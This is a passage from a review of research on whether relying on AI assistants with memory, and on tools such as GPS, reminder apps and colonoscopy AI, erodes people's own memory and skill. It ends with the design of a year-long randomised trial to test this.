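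Displaying the memories would restore that clue. Jain and colleagues suggest, but did not test, keeping the user's profile visible at the top of the chat and marking which details informed each answer. The nearest evidence comes from the MemoSync experiment with coding agents, where people who saw memory entries as the agent was about to use them were better at judging whether it had applied them. Nobody appears to have tested whether a display helps people catch a false memory behind an answer. A display would probably help most with errors that users can recognise on sight, such as a preference they have outgrown, and less with a planted recommendation or a dose they have forgotten.

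Users can also use the researchers' method and ask the same question with memory switched off. For the job search, comparing the two lists would show which kinds of work had disappeared, although some differences would be due to chance. For the cold remedy, the answer without memory would again include the general warning about other medicines. It couldn't show whether the stored dose was right, because the assistant wouldn't be using it.

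## Studies over months and years

Switching off an assistant's memory for one question shows how memory affects the answer, but not how a year of relying on that memory has affected the user. Suppose a user who gave an assistant their medicine doses in February can't name them the following winter. They may never have learned the doses, because they had no reason to. They may have lost the habit of trying to remember such things, but would start again if the assistant disappeared. Or their ability to learn new facts may have weakened from lack of use. This last possibility would be the most serious, because it would also affect facts they never gave the assistant.

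A one-hour experiment can show that people didn't learn something they had saved, but an hour is too short for an ability to fade. Comparing heavy and light users of a memory aid covers a longer period, but the results may reflect reverse causation, in which poor memory leads people to use the aid. In the experiments with word pairs, people who doubted their memory asked for more help, so heavy users might remember less even if the aid had done them no harm. Reverse causation can also make technology look beneficial. If people with failing memories give up their phones, the remaining phone users will have better memories on average, whether or not phones help.

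### Drivers and satellite navigation

Many drivers have relied on satellite navigation (GPS) to find routes for years. People who follow GPS along a route learn less about that route than people who use a map or find their own way. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked whether frequent GPS users are also worse at finding their way without it in a place new to all participants.

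Researchers estimated the total hours of GPS use for 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, then tested them in two virtual mazes. In one, pairs of paths led away from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Drivers learned which path in each pair led to an object, and the researchers then paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned where an object lay in relation to the landmarks could still find it, but one who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would take the wrong path. After the other maze, drivers drew a map of it.

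Drivers with more GPS experience scored slightly lower on the first test with new pairs and on the map. The correlation was −0.22 in both cases, so GPS experience accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. These drivers also noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), but they learned the mazes about as quickly as the others. The link is weak, and the results don't show whether the GPS use or the poorer performance came first.

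Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a follow-up, and only 13 drivers returned for one about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to have less favourable changes in their maps (a correlation of −0.52) and in the second test with new pairs (−0.68). With so few people, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. On the first test with new pairs, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers calculated 22 such correlations, seven of which passed their threshold, and warn that some may be spurious.

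The researchers still think GPS probably caused the decline, because people who used it more did not rate their sense of direction as worse. This argument is weak because the ratings were a poor guide to performance. Drivers who rated themselves highly did no better in the maze with the map. In the other maze, they learned faster but made more mistakes once the pairs changed. In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS use and changes in these ratings could have been anything from −0.92 to 0.98, so the follow-up can't rule out reverse causation.

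Other research makes reverse causation more plausible. According to *How is GPS used*, several studies have found that people who depend more on GPS have a poorer opinion of their sense of direction and feel more anxious about finding their way. People with this anxiety have a good reason to use GPS.

If GPS does cause some of the difference, drivers may simply have stopped paying attention to their surroundings. Similarly, a tenant who uses an assistant could stop making a mental note of a date when the landlord mentions it. The Montreal results don't show whether the tenant could still learn the date by trying.

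### Older adults who use digital devices

If years of relying on devices damaged memory in general, older people who used them most should be doing worse. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, tested this "digital dementia" hypothesis against the opposite idea, that using technology helps preserve mental abilities. They combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age at the start was about 69.

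People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment (odds ratio 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). In the long-term studies, which followed people for an average of about six years, users declined at about three-quarters of the rate of non-users (hazard ratio 0.74, interval 0.66 to 0.84).

Wealthier, healthier and better-educated people are more likely to own computers and less likely to develop dementia, but the link between the two remained when Benge and Scullin accounted for these differences. According to a summary of their work, *Does use of digital technologies help or harm* (2026), they also examined whether studies had adjusted for social support.

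Reverse causation is harder to exclude. An American study, *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, tracked when people started and stopped doing things online. Those who stopped shopping online had a faster decline in memory for events, and those who began ordering repeat prescriptions online had a slower decline in orientation. Online shopping may help to keep memory sharp, but failing memory may also make people stop shopping online, for example because they forget their passwords. Benge and Scullin accept that researchers still need to test causes in both directions.

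Long-term evidence on internet use in particular is sparser. *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, a review of 31 studies, found only two that reported hazard ratios, both of which favoured internet users.

These results are evidence against the fear that ordinary use of technology causes widespread cognitive decline. They are much weaker evidence about assistants with memory, because "digital technology" includes emailing friends and learning new software as well as storing facts. Many of the people in these studies had to work out unfamiliar devices for themselves, which may have been good for them. Using an assistant that takes notes by itself requires no such effort. The studies also measured impairment and general decline, and a person can do well on a cognitive test without remembering personal details such as when their lease ends.

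### Reminders for people with memory problems

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by choosing at random who gets an aid. *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning* (2022) randomly assigned 52 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, aged about 75 on average, to use either a reminder app or a voice recorder app for four weeks. Both groups said their memory for everyday intentions had improved a great deal. They carried out about 52% of the tasks the researchers set, such as phoning the laboratory on certain days. The reminder app gave better results in the first week, and the voice recorder in the fourth.

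Everyone had an aid, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the apps. Some may have come from the training, or from people expecting to improve. The trial also measured how well people managed with help, not what they could remember without it. *Smartphone-Based Solutions for Prospective Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia*, from the TechANS Lab at the University of Texas, describes a larger trial that will compare a reminder app with a paper system in 200 people and test them again after three and six months.

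Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026) report a much longer trial in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*. They randomly assigned 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden to usual care, either alone or with a tablet app that reminded them about medicines and appointments. After 18 months, the app group scored 0.17 points higher (95% confidence interval from 0.27 lower to 0.61 higher) on a 30-point test of memory, attention and other abilities. The app therefore probably did little harm to general ability, at least among those who stayed in the trial.

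The app didn't clearly help people take their medicines either. Nurses counted leftover pills and estimated that 47% of the app group were taking both main medicines as prescribed, compared with 39% of the others. That difference could have been due to chance (p = .12). The app group had a slightly better quality of life, by 0.75 points on a scale from 13 to 52, but this result disappeared in the analysis the researchers had originally planned.

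About 40% of participants dropped out, and many of the rest didn't use the app much. The median user opened it 125 times in the first year, or about once every three days. The app also included memory games, which might have offset any harm from the reminders. Ghani and colleagues left people out of the pill counts if their dose changed during the trial. This kept the comparison fair but removed the people whose records were most likely to be out of date.

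### Endoscopists on days without AI

Evidence that months of working with AI can weaken an expert's unaided performance comes mainly from one study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

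Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors may have missed more growths. He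 also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no record of how long doctors spent looking.

Some of the study's own figures also raise doubts. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below the rate before AI arrived. If the AI helped, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that doctors had become less careful even when using it, though the gap could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The fall was 15 percentage points among the five female doctors and 3 among the 14 men, so a few doctors may have had a large influence on the result.

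A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

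| Patients with a growth detected | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after AI assistance ended. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Doctors might look less carefully on days without AI while they still have it on others, and look carefully again once it is permanently removed.

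The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. The less experienced doctors were still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%. The trial would also have missed any change in how often doctors found very small growths.

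A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection either. But a letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, perhaps because the AI drew their attention to trivial growths. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study.

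In a letter with the same title as that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe its finding as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise the part of a job that a tool does reliably less and turn their attention to other parts. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them, for example by scheduling regular practice without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

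Little of this carries over to remembering a dose. Spotting a growth on a moving picture takes constant attention and years of training, whereas anyone can relearn a dose from the pharmacy label in a few seconds. Checking an assistant's answers is a closer parallel. A user whose assistant has been right for months may read its answers less carefully, as the Polish doctors may have looked less carefully at the screen. The doctors knew when the AI was off, and their centres kept records that revealed the drop, but a user has no such record of the errors they have missed.

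### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to use the same assistant with memory on or off and follow them for about a year. The four-month diary study with the AI companion Luke shows that part of this is practical, but each participant used Luke at every memory level, so the study couldn't show the effects of relying on one level long-term.

The trial would need to be large. Suppose 50% of people without the memory feature would notice a wrong lease date in an answer, and 40% of people with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 385 people in each group to finish the trial. If 40% dropped out, as in the Spanish and Swedish trial, they would have to recruit nearly 1,300 people in total. They would also need the company's help to keep the memory system unchanged for a year.

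People in both groups could keep relying on calendars, notes and their spouses, because the aim is to measure the effect of adding the memory feature to ordinary life. With participants' permission, the researchers would collect copies of prescriptions and leases as these changed. Facts that are new during the year matter most, since people may already know older ones by heart. The researchers should avoid asking about these facts during the year, because each question would let participants rehearse the answer.

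At the end, participants would put their phones away and name their medicines, doses and important dates. They would also study the details of an invented patient. Only half of each group would know that a memory test was coming, as in the experiments on copying patterns. The results would help distinguish between the three explanations for a forgotten dose.

| Where the group with memory does worse | Likely explanation |
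|---|---|
| Only on facts about themselves | They never learned or rehearsed those facts |
| Also on the invented patient, but only when they expect no test | They have lost the habit of trying to remember |
| Also on the invented patient when they expect a test | Their ability to learn has weakened |

To test oversight, the researchers would plant errors in some of the assistant's answers and leave others correct, so that participants couldn't do well by doubting everything. Participants would first use the answers for an ordinary task, such as drafting a letter to a landlord, which would show whether they notice errors without a warning. The researchers would then tell them that some answers were wrong and ask them to find the errors. Participants could consult their own documents at this stage, so someone who has forgotten a date but checks the lease should pass.

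The researchers shouldn't plant a wrong dose of a medicine the participant really takes, because the participant might later remember it as genuine, even after a correction. They could use the invented patient's doses instead.

Memory for the reasons behind a decision needs a different test. Before discussing a job offer with the assistant, participants in both groups would write down what they thought of it and give the researchers a dated copy. Months later, they would recall their reasons, and the researchers would compare these with the original note and with what the assistant had said. If people with the memory feature more often gave the assistant's reasons as their own, the feature would be changing their beliefs about themselves as well as their recall.

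Finally, everyone would spend a month or two with memory off and then learn about a second invented patient. If the group that had been using memory caught up, a year of relying on it would have changed their habits without lasting harm to their ability to remember, though they would still have to relearn their own doses from the label.
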